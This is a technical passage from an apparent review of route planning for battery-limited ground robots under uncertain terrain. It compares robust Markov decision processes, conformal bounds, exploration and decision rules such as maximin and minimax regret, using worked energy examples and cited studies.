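Knowing the ground type matters most in new places. When Eder and Steinbauer-Wagner replaced the ground labels with random noise, the error barely changed in the training area but rose from 12.8% to 17.4% in the new area. They suggest that the error on mud may be high partly because the new area had too few mud samples to be representative. Both studies leave out cases where the robot got stuck, so their reported errors apply only to ground the robot could cross.

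Other predictors have had less demanding tests. *Conv1D Energy-Aware Path Planner for Mobile Robots in Unstructured Environments* (2021) describes a network that learns from the robot's own driving how point clouds (three-dimensional scans of the terrain ahead) relate to energy use. The tests simulated driving on scans of real terrain with uniform friction, so they cover the shape of the ground but not unfamiliar soil. Visca, Powell and colleagues present a probabilistic successor in *Probabilistic Meta-Conv1D Driving Energy Prediction for Mobile Robots in Unstructured Terrains* (2022) and name unknown, constantly varying terrain as a source of uncertainty. *Data-Driven Autoregressive Power Prediction for GTernal Robots in the Robotarium* (2026) notes a shift in recent work from physical formulas to models trained on data, but its own robots drive in a laboratory.

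### Planning against the worst probabilities

A robust Markov decision process (MDP) replaces each estimated probability with a set of plausible ones and plans against the worst in the set. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, developed the method independently. It works as follows:

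1. For each state and action, count how often each outcome followed in past data.
2. Form the set of all probabilities that fit the counts well enough, for instance at 95% confidence.
3. Start at the end of the trip, where the remaining cost is known, and work backwards. For each action, find the probabilities in the set that make the average remaining cost highest.
4. Pick the action for which this worst average is lowest, and use its value when calculating the step before.

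In symbols, the value of a state s is

v(s) = min over actions a of [cost of a + max over p in the set of Σ p(t) v(t)]

where t runs over the possible next states.

One way to build the set is to keep every p for which Σ f ln(f/p) is at most a limit γ, where f are the observed frequencies. With two outcomes and 95% confidence, γ is about 1.92 divided by the number of observations. The table applies this to Route A when a fifth of past trips encountered soft ground. The approximation behind γ is rough when there are only ten trips.

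| Past trips | Plausible chance of soft ground | Highest plausible average energy | Choice on energy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% to 50% | 100 Wh | Route B |
| 100 | 13% to 29% | 83 Wh | Route A |
| 1,000 | 18% to 23% | 78 Wh | Route A |

With more data, the planner goes back to Route A, which risks stranding the vehicle. A robust MDP limits only the worst-case average of whatever cost the designer chooses. If the designer sets the cost at 1 for stranding and 0 otherwise, that average is the highest plausible chance of stranding, which is 50%, 29% or 23% in the three rows. The planner then picks Route B in all three.

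Iyengar tested the method on randomly generated problems about when to stop a process. Planning at 95% confidence gave up about 15% of the reward if the estimated probabilities were exactly right, but earned more than 2.5 times as much as ordinary planning under the worst probabilities in the set. Because the method optimises for the worst case, it is bound to do better there, but the gain was large relative to the loss. Iyengar thinks this may be because the two policies differed in only a few critical states.

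Robust planning requires only modest extra computation. In Iyengar's tests of a related type of problem, the robust calculation took about twice as long as the ordinary one with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

If the true probabilities lie in the set, the policy's true average cost is guaranteed to be no higher than the calculated worst case. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) leave as an exercise the proof that this bound holds at least as often as the set contains the true probabilities. The guarantee no longer applies if the ground has changed since the data were collected, or if the vehicle moves to soil that the data do not cover.

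### When places share the same soil

The step-by-step calculation assumes that the worst-case probabilities at one place do not restrict those at another. This assumption is called rectangularity, and Iyengar warns that it is not always appropriate.

A robust planner can be too cautious if it assumes the worst for each type of terrain separately. Suppose a route crosses clay, which rain makes slippery, and dry sand, which rain makes firmer. The weather cannot be bad for both at once, but the planner still plans for the worst clay and the worst sand on the same trip. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) studies models in which shared factors drive the probabilities in many states, and shows that, under a certain assumption, a planner can still compute the best robust policy efficiently. For general uncertainty sets, Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst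 case for a single policy can be NP-hard.

A planner can also be too optimistic if it treats legs as independent when they share the same soil. In the example of ten legs with one soil, the vehicle gets stranded half the time. A robust planner that makes this error and puts the chance of a bad leg between 40% and 60% calculates a worst-case risk of only 17%. After a bad first leg, the true chance that each later leg is bad is 100%, which is outside the planner's range. The designer can fix this by adding the soil to the model's state, so that the plan uses what the first leg showed.

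### Limits that hold for many distributions

A distributionally robust chance constraint requires the probability of failure to stay within ε for every distribution in a set:

max over P in the set of P(E > usable energy) ≤ ε

In one simple version, the set contains every distribution that can be made from the estimate by moving at most a share δ of the total probability from some outcomes to others. The highest failure probability in the set is then the estimated one plus δ, up to 100%. With δ at 20%, the planner would plan for a 40% risk on Route A, which is the true risk in the changed example. To meet a 2% limit with δ at 1%, a plan needs an estimated risk of at most 1%.

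Another version uses only the mean and standard deviation, as in Cantelli's inequality, which sets the margin when the shape of the distribution is unknown. Its guarantee holds for any distribution with the stated mean and standard deviation, but no longer applies if those numbers are wrong. For Route A, the believed mean of 76 Wh and standard deviation of 32 Wh imply that at most 20% of trips take 140 Wh or more. If soft ground is twice as likely as believed, 40% of trips do.

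### Bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction turns a predictor's past errors into a bound without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose a vehicle has made 99 trips that were not used to train its energy predictor. For each trip, the planner divides the energy used by the energy predicted, then sorts the 99 ratios. For 95% confidence, it uses the 95th smallest ratio. If that ratio is 1.12, a new trip predicted to use 85 Wh gets a bound of 95.2 Wh, so a vehicle with 100 Wh can make the trip.

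If the new trip is of the same kind as the other 99, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five largest. In general, with n past trips and a permitted risk δ, the planner uses the past ratio in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting up from the smallest. A risk of 2% therefore requires at least 49 trips, and with exactly 49 the planner has to use the largest past ratio.

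The guarantee no longer holds when the new trip differs from the earlier ones, for example because of a new soil, a wet season or worn wheels. It also holds only on average over all trips. Mud made up about 5.6% of the samples in Eder and Steinbauer-Wagner's new area, so a bound that held for 95% of all the samples there could still fail on almost nine in ten of the mud samples. A separate bound for each soil solves this but requires enough data from each soil.

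Route selection can also break the assumption. If the planner compares many routes and picks the one with the lowest energy bound, it tends to pick routes whose energy use it has underestimated, so errors on the chosen routes will be worse than those on the trips used to set the bound.

### Measuring instead of guarding

A vehicle can also reduce its uncertainty about the terrain by collecting data as it drives. Grand-Clément gives an example with two actions and two possible worlds. In one world, the first action always leads to a good state and the second to a bad one, and in the other the reverse is true. A planner that must always follow the same rule can do no better than toss a coin at each visit, but one that remembers the first result makes the right choice every time after that.

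In *Energy-efficient Path Planning for Ground Robots by Combining Air and Ground Measurements*, Wei and Isler (2019) photograph the area with a drone and use a neural network to label the ground as corn, grass or dirt road. Grass took between 50 and 70 J per metre on average at different sites, so a label alone does not determine energy use. Concrete took 40 J per metre at one site.

The planner predicts energy use with a Gaussian process, which assumes that points with the same terrain label have related energy use, and that points with different labels do not. The relationship is stronger the closer the points are. As the robot drives, it measures its energy use, updates the estimates for ground with the same label and plans its route again. For ground types it has not measured, it starts with the lowest energy use seen on earlier drives, so it tries them if they might lead to a route that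 uses less energy. In one simulation that started with a high estimate instead, the robot never tried a type of ground that would have saved energy.

In four simulated environments, the method used 1% to 20% more energy than the best possible route, compared with 14% to 105% more for the shortest path and 21% to 52% more for a planner that learned from driving but had no ground labels. On a farm, the robot used about 20% less energy on a 58.5 m dirt route (3,729 J) than on the 54.9 m direct route (4,648 J). On a shorter pair of routes, it saved 12%. These are only two comparisons, and both are with the shortest path rather than a planner that used average energy use for each type of ground.

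Starting with low energy estimates is the opposite of robust planning, and the method does not account for a battery limit. In the two-route example, it could send the vehicle onto Route A to test the ground. With 100 Wh, that is safe only if the vehicle recognises soft ground before it has used more than 4 Wh. A planner can combine the two approaches by letting the vehicle explore only while it has enough energy to turn back.

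The vehicle would do better still if a scout could tell before departure whether Route A was firm. It would take Route A when it was firm and Route B otherwise, using an average of 65.6 Wh if the chance of soft ground is 20% and 71.2 Wh if it is 40%. That would save 22.4 Wh or 16.8 Wh compared with always taking Route B. A scout powered by the vehicle's battery could use at most 8 Wh, because Route B may need the other 92. Drone photographs, like those taken from orbit, may show the type of ground but not how loose it is. Banerjee, Harrison and colleagues (2020) make the same point about rovers getting stuck in sand in *Adaptive Meta-Learning for Identification of Rover-Terrain Dynamics*, and use data from the rover's own driving to update predictions of how it will move. *METAVerse* (2023) similarly uses recent driving data to adapt a general model for off-road vehicles to the local ground.

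A little local data can make energy predictions much more accurate. *Predicting Energy Consumption of Ground Robots On Uneven Terrains* also tested a simple formula based on friction and gravity. With one friction value fitted to a third of the field, its average error on the rest was 23.6%. Refitting the friction on each five-metre stretch to predict the next one reduced the error to 10.8%, close to the neural network's 9.1%. On the dirt playground, five minutes of further training on local data cut the network's error from 19.6% to between 9% and 12%.

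However, the five-metre result applies only to the next five metres, and a battery planner has to make predictions for the whole route. The vehicle also cannot use its driving data to detect soil changes it has not yet reached.

### Is a set less arbitrary than a probability?

A designer could choose the wrong set of probabilities as easily as the wrong single probability. If the set for Route A ran from 10% to 30%, it would exclude the true probability of 40%, and the guarantee would not apply.

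Planners can derive the uncertainty set from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses past observations to build a region that contains the unknown probabilities with a confidence level the designer chooses. Choosing that level is still a judgement, but operators can state and defend it.

A set is also easier to get right than a single number, because it only has to contain the true value. If the true chance is 40%, an estimate of 20% is wrong, but a set from 10% to 50% is still correct. If the set is wider than necessary, the vehicle loses some energy by taking Route B. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) reports that in a path-planning example, the robust plan had a much better worst-case average travel time even with only a crude guess of the level of uncertainty.

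Aircraft routing shows why a rough set can be better than a precise forecast. Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong found in *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty* that the best route around a storm was very sensitive to the storm's probability. Forecasts at the time had a false-alarm rate of 75% and detected only 28% of storms, while the US Federal Aviation Administration wanted a false-alarm rate of at most 20% and detection of at least 80%. The researchers built a 95% set from counts of how past storms had developed.

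For soil that no vehicle has crossed, there are no counts, so the uncertainty set comes from someone's judgement, just as a probability would. Even with data, the kind of set matters. Suppose a vehicle has made 50 trips without meeting soft ground. A set built from Σ f ln(f/p), where f is an outcome's observed frequency and p is its possible probability, still allows a chance of soft ground of up to nearly 4%. Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe a version that swaps f and p. If the designer centres it on the observed frequencies, it allows no chance of soft ground. They therefore require a reference distribution that gives every outcome some probability, and somebody has to decide how much. Neither set can include an outcome that the designer left out of the model, such as a crust that gives way.

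## When is a conservative plan worth its cost?

For a vehicle with 100 Wh of usable energy, Route B takes more energy on average than Route A but removes a 20% risk of stranding. To decide whether Route B is worthwhile, the operators need three values on one scale, such as money: V for arriving, L for the loss if the vehicle is stranded, and c for one watt-hour. L includes the price of the vehicle, any cost of recovering it, and the value of the work it would have done later.

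### The break-even point

A stranded vehicle can spend only the 100 Wh it has, not the 140 Wh that soft ground would take. Route A therefore uses 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68 Wh on average. Route B uses 88 Wh, and the vehicle always arrives. The expected values are:

Route A: 0.8V − 0.2L − 68c

Route B: V − 88c

Route A is better when 20c > 0.2(V + L), which simplifies to

c > (V + L) / 100

Route A is worth taking only if one watt-hour is worth more than 1% of V + L. V and L are added because the operators lose both when the vehicle is stranded. A cheap vehicle on a valuable errand can therefore need as much caution as an expensive vehicle on a minor one. The break-even penalty of 60 Wh for an expected-case planner is the same result, because that calculation already counted a stranded trip as 140 Wh instead of 100.

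For any two plans, the cautious one is better if V + L is larger than the extra energy it uses divided by how much it reduces the chance of stranding. For the two routes, this threshold is 20 Wh / 0.2 = 100 Wh.

In the simulated lunar trip, a risk limit added 2.5 hours and cut the highest predicted risk from 23% to 1.7%. Dividing the added time by the reduction in risk gives about 12 hours, so the limit was worthwhile if losing the rover and its remaining work would be worse than losing 12 hours of the rover's time. Even if the true reduction in risk was only a tenth as large, this threshold would rise to only about five days.

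If soft ground has probability p instead of 20%, Route A is better when

p < 28c / (V + L + 40c)

Route A saves 28 Wh on firm ground, but on soft ground the vehicle uses an extra 40 Wh before it strands. With V = 100, L = 900 and c = 1, Route A is better only if p is below 28/1,040, or about 2.7%.

### Three rules for the same choice

The table shows each plan's payoff with these values, using Route B's average energy use of 88 Wh. It includes the plan of starting on Route A and turning back after using 3 Wh if the ground is soft. Regret is how far a plan's payoff falls below the best payoff available in the same conditions.

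| Plan | Payoff on firm ground | Payoff on soft ground | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 40 | −1,000 | 1,012 |
| Route B | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Start on Route A, turn back if soft | 40 | 6 | 6 |

Besides expected value, operators could use maximin, which comes from Abraham Wald's work and picks the plan whose lowest payoff is highest. Minimax regret, from Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares several decision rules by the axioms they satisfy.

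Maximin and minimax regret both select Route B over Route A, whatever the probability of soft ground. Expected value also selects B unless that probability is below 2.7%, so all three rules select B at the example's 20%.

Maximin and minimax regret disagree once the vehicle can turn back. Maximin still picks Route B, because its worst-case value is 12, compared with 6 for turning back. Minimax regret picks turning back, and so does expected value as long as the chance of soft ground is below 82%. Choosing Route B over turning back gives up 28 on firm ground to gain 6 on soft ground.

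### Planning against an opponent

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered it reasonable to minimise the worst expected loss when probabilities for the conditions don't exist or are unknown to the decision maker, as with soil no vehicle has crossed. He also showed that, under fairly general conditions, this leads to the same choice as minimising expected loss under the least favourable probabilities. In the example, a planner that always takes Route B acts like an expected-value planner that puts the chance of soft ground at 2.7% or more.

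Wald treated the decision as a two-player zero-sum game. The comparison is weak when the second player is the terrain. An opponent would make Route A soft to strand the vehicle, but the softness of the ground does not depend on the route the planner picks.

Savage's main objection to maximin is that it can lead people to disregard evidence. In his example, someone suspects that a ladder is defective. Replacing it has a payoff of −1 whether or not it is sound. Using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is not. Someone following maximin buys a new ladder whatever any test of the old one shows.

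A maximin planner would also ignore a reliable scout when choosing between the two routes. Suppose the scout tests Route A before departure, never mistakes firm ground for soft, and misses soft ground 1% of the time. A vehicle that follows the scout's advice gets 40 on firm ground. On soft ground it averages 0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 1.9, which is below 12, so a maximin planner always takes Route B instead. Even a perfect scout would not raise the worst payoff above 12. A minimax-regret planner does follow the 99% scout, because its largest average regret is then about 10, compared with 28 for always taking Route B.

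When both routes can fail, maximin can keep a vehicle at home, as the hard constraint does with 90 Wh. Majumdar and Pavone remark that an autonomous car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. For a delivery robot with 90 Wh and L at only 10, Route A is worth 12 on average, but a maximin planner chooses the certain payoff of 0 from staying put.

### Limiting regret

Savage defended minimax regret as a rule of thumb for cases where the largest regret is small compared with what other plans risk. A planner who chooses Route B can tell any critic that the choice gives up at most 28, whereas Route A could give up more. The argument appeals most to someone whose probabilities are too vague to act on.

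The rule's weakness is that it ignores probabilities even when everyone agrees on them. Savage imagined an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that conventional car engines would be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, a bettor would toss a coin to choose a side, although nearly everybody would have bet against obsolescence. Similarly, even if the chance of soft ground on Route A were one in a million, following the rule would still mean taking Route B and giving up 28 on practically every trip.

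The full form of the rule allows random choices. The vehicle would then take Route A on a random 2.7% of trips, which lowers the largest average regret from 28 to 27.2, but few operators would risk a rover for such a small reduction.

Adding an option can also change which of the existing options minimax regret selects. Savage credits this objection to Herman Chernoff and compares it to a shopper who switches from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has geese. Suppose rain softens Route A, and a new Route C crosses sand that rain makes firmer. Route C takes 100 Wh when dry and 50 Wh after rain.

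| Plan | Payoff when dry | Payoff after rain | Largest regret without Route C | Largest regret with Route C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route B | 12 | 12 | 28 | 38 |
| Start on Route A, turn back if soft | 40 | 6 | 6 | 44 |
| Route C | 0 | 50 | not available | 40 |

Adding Route C makes Route B the choice instead of turning back. Savage accepted that a rule with this property cannot be said to find the best plan, and he defended it only as a practical compromise. In the 1971 preface to the second edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" methods of statistics.

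### The case for and against expected value

Expected value avoids these problems. It uses whatever evidence the vehicle has, and Route C cannot change the ranking of the other plans. It also accounts for the stakes, since a larger L lowers the acceptable risk.

Expected-case planning needs numbers that may not exist. With V + L at 1,000, the best route depends on whether the chance of soft ground is 1% or 5%, so the planner has to know which is right. A wrong L is just as harmful. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be satisfied to hear that, on average, a car does not crash. They accept that designers can make an average sensitive to risk by adding penalties, but warn that this can become "cost function hacking", where poorly chosen penalties lead to irrational behaviour. In their view, averages suit costs without rare, very large values, and worst-case planning suits low-level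 control, such as keeping a robot on a planned path.

When the operators of an energy-limited vehicle have usable probabilities, expected value with a realistic L is the best rule. When they have only a range of probabilities, the break-even point shows whether the uncertainty affects the choice of route. If every plausible chance of soft ground is above 2.7%, Route B is better than Route A, and a more exact estimate would not change the choice.

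### What moves the break-even point

The table applies the break-even formula to Route A with 100 Wh and c = 1. V + L is everything the operators lose when the vehicle gets stranded.

| Situation | V + L | Route A is better if the chance of soft ground is below |
|---|---|---|
| Staff carry the vehicle to its goal at a cost of 10 | 10 | 56% |
| The delivery fails, but recovering the vehicle costs nothing | 100 | 20% |
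| The example | 1,000 | 2.7% |
| Vehicle ten times as valuable, or a much more important goal | 10,000 | 0.28% |
| Irreplaceable vehicle | 100,000 | 0.03% |

Easy recovery helps less if the vehicle has to start again. If staff bring it back to the start, recharge it, and send it down Route B, stranding costs the collection fee plus 88 for the second trip. With a 20% chance of soft ground, Route A then has a lower expected cost than Route B only if the fee is below 12.

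Caution also matters more when the goal is available only once, because stranding then loses all of V, whereas a vehicle that can try again the next day may only arrive late. Stranding also puts future work at risk. A rover that could make 100 more trips worth 12 each has another 1,200 to lose. That part of L shrinks as the mission nears its end, so a risk that was too large in the first month may be reasonable in the last.

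Poorly known probabilities favour caution because taking Route B when Route A was firm loses only 28, while taking Route A when it was soft loses 1,012. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of soft ground is below 2.7%, a vehicle would need about 110 independent trips without meeting any. With V + L at 10,000, it would need more than 1,000 such trips, and a planetary rover crossing new ground has made none.

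Shared soil also strengthens the case for a conservative plan. In the ten-leg example, it raised the chance of stranding from 5.5% to 50%. With V + L at 1,000, that raises the expected loss from stranding from 55 to 500.

The timing of detection matters just as much. If the vehicle recognises soft ground after using 4 Wh, starting on Route A and turning back when necessary is worth 32.8 on average, compared with 12 for Route B. If the vehicle recognises it only after using 5 Wh, one retreat in four fails and the average drops to −17.6. A sensor that detects soft ground slightly earlier can therefore be worth more than a better estimate of how common soft ground is.

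A large battery removes most of the reason for caution. With 150 Wh, minimax regret and maximin both still wrongly select Route B over Route A, which is a good reason not to use either rule when the only consequence of a bad trip is extra energy use.

### One rover or a fleet

Having many vehicles makes the average a better guide to the total loss when their risks are independent, but it does not by itself change the break-even point, since each stranded vehicle still costs V + L. If 100 vehicles each take Route A over independent ground, 20 strand on average and the chance that more than 30 strand is below 1%, so an operator can budget for the losses. If all 100 cross the same soil, there is a 20% chance of losing every one.

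Majumdar and Pavone make the same distinction with an imaginary Robot Certification Agency, which requires each owner to pay a deposit large enough to cover a robot's possible costs. They argue that the deposit for two robots should never exceed the sum of their separate deposits, because one robot's success can offset the other's failure. If the two always do badly together, the joint deposit should equal that sum.

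Suppose the agency sets the deposit at the average cost of the worst 20% of outcomes (the CVaR). One vehicle on Route A costs 1,000 when it strands (the vehicle and its 100 Wh), so its deposit is 1,000. Two vehicles need a combined deposit of 1,248 if their ground conditions are independent, but 2,000 if they cross the same soil.

Shared soil can also help a fleet, because one vehicle can test the ground for the rest. Sending a single vehicle down Route A is worth −168 on average, which is 180 less than Route B. If it arrives, which has a probability of 0.8, each later vehicle saves 28 by following it. The expected saving is 22.4 per follower, so the test is worthwhile with at least nine followers, or a fleet of ten. This assumes that waiting has no penalty and that 900 fully accounts for the loss of a vehicle.

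Delivery companies face a version of this problem with electric freight vehicles, which often have to complete a city route without recharging. In *The electric vehicle routing problem with energy consumption uncertainty*, Pelletier, Jabali and Laporte (2019) look for the cheapest set of routes that gives strong guarantees against running out of battery. Their tests show a trade-off between cost and risk.

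*Adaptive robust electric vehicle routing under energy consumption uncertainty* measures that trade-off for vans that can recharge on the way. For four 40-customer problems, the table compares plans based on forecast energy use with robust plans that allow for 6 or 12 bad road segments, a limit called the budget of uncertainty. Each percentage is the share of simulated scenarios in which a plan met both the battery limits and the delivery times, with consumption per kilometre within 10% of the forecast. The cost in brackets is the energy charged plus a penalty for any failure.

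| Problem | Forecast plan | Robust plan, 6 bad segments | Robust plan, 12 bad segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| C103, 5 vans | 35.4% (739) | 56.4% (736) | 99.8% (715) |
| C202, 4 vans | 80.9% (524) | 99.8% (534) | 100% (553) |
| C208, 4 vans | 100% (525) | 100% (526) | 100% (531) |
| R102, 12 vans | 16.6% (1,019) | 47.5% (982) | 60.7% (959) |

In C103 and R102, caution lowers the total cost once failures are included. In C208, the forecast plan always works, so caution adds about 1% to the cost with no benefit. In C202, it makes sense to stop after the first step of caution, which raises the cost by 2% and prevents nearly all failures. The second step adds another 3.6% to remove the last 0.2%.

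In R102, adding a twelfth van raised the forecast plan's success rate from 12.2% to 16.6% of scenarios, still far below the robust plan's rate with 12 vans.

Most plans in the study succeeded more often when nearby roads had similar energy consumption than when each road's consumption was drawn independently from a normal distribution. But consumption on each road also varied less in the scenarios with similar roads, with a standard deviation of 5% rather than 10%, so the comparison doesn't show that shared conditions are harmless.

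Where a charger is always close, a fleet can plan for average conditions and use a simple recharging rule to guard against running out of energy. *A Stochastic Electric Vehicle Routing Problem under Uncertain Energy Consumption* (Spinelli, Bezzi and colleagues, 2025) minimises the expected duration of the routes, including charging. Whenever a van's battery falls to a set threshold, it leaves its route at once, recharges, and continues to the next customer in the original order. In one 40-customer example, raising the threshold from 20% to 40% of capacity reduced the number of routes from four to two. A more cautious threshold need not require more vans, though Spinelli and colleagues attribute such effects mainly to how customers happen to fit into routes.

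Vans that can charge only at their depot do not have this option. Rojas, Jabali and colleagues (2026) study this case, with overnight charging, in *Planning robust routes and charging schedules under energy consumption uncertainty*. These vans are closer to a rover on a single battery charge, although a tow truck can still reach a stranded van.

### Who should set the accepted risk?

Setting a risk limit implicitly puts a value on the vehicle. Suppose operators accept Route A, which saves 28 Wh on firm ground, only if the chance of stranding is at most 2%. By the break-even formula, they act as if V + L were 1,360 Wh. A limit of 1% implies 2,760 Wh, and 0.1% implies about 28,000 Wh. Operators can check a proposed limit by asking whether the implied value is plausible.

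By itself, a limit on stranding risk doesn't account for what the vehicle gains by taking the risk. A planner with a 2% limit would accept a 2% risk to save 1 Wh, even if V + L is 1,000, so that the expected loss is 20. The planner should therefore include the expected loss from stranding when it compares plans that meet the limit.

A separate limit on the probability of failure is most useful when operators cannot or should not convert the harm into energy. Wald suggested capping the probability of one kind of error when the errors differ completely in kind, such as when one kills people and the other loses money. A drone that might fall on a road calls for such a cap, as does a vehicle that rescuers would have to reach in a storm if it were stranded. For a rover with nobody nearby, the loss is large but of the same kind as the lost science, so converting it into energy is easier to defend.

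The vehicle's owners or the mission's leaders can set V and L while engineers estimate the terrain probabilities. Savage compared this kind of group decision to that of a jury, whose members share the values in the law but may disagree about the facts.

Engineers may still disagree about the chance of soft ground. Suppose nine put it at 1% and one puts it at 10%. The nine think choosing Route B gives up 17.6 on average, while the tenth thinks choosing Route A gives up 76. Savage proposed a group rule that minimizes the largest of these losses, which selects Route B. He admitted that the rule is undemocratic because it ignores how many people hold each opinion. Averaging the losses over all ten engineers selects Route A, with an average loss of 7.6 compared with 15.8 for Route B. Averaging is reasonable if all ten have the same information, but not if the tenth is the only one who has driven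 on similar ground.

When a failure could harm outsiders, the owner's valuation is not enough, because the owner doesn't bear the whole loss. Majumdar and Pavone expect that governments may one day require robots to use approved measures of risk, and point to the pressure that aviation regulators already face over drones. There is a precedent in banking, where the Basel Committee, which sets international standards, replaced value at risk with CVaR for judging market risk in 2014. The choice of measure can matter as much as the probabilities. For Route A, the imaginary agency would ask for a deposit of 248 if it used the average, 530 for the worst 40% of outcomes, and 1,000 for the worst case.

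Majumdar and Pavone also suggest learning a risk measure from how people judge risk in a given task. Such a measure would reproduce people's habits along with their values. A planner that learned from Perseverance's operators, who seem to schedule too few optional activities, would probably be too cautious as well.
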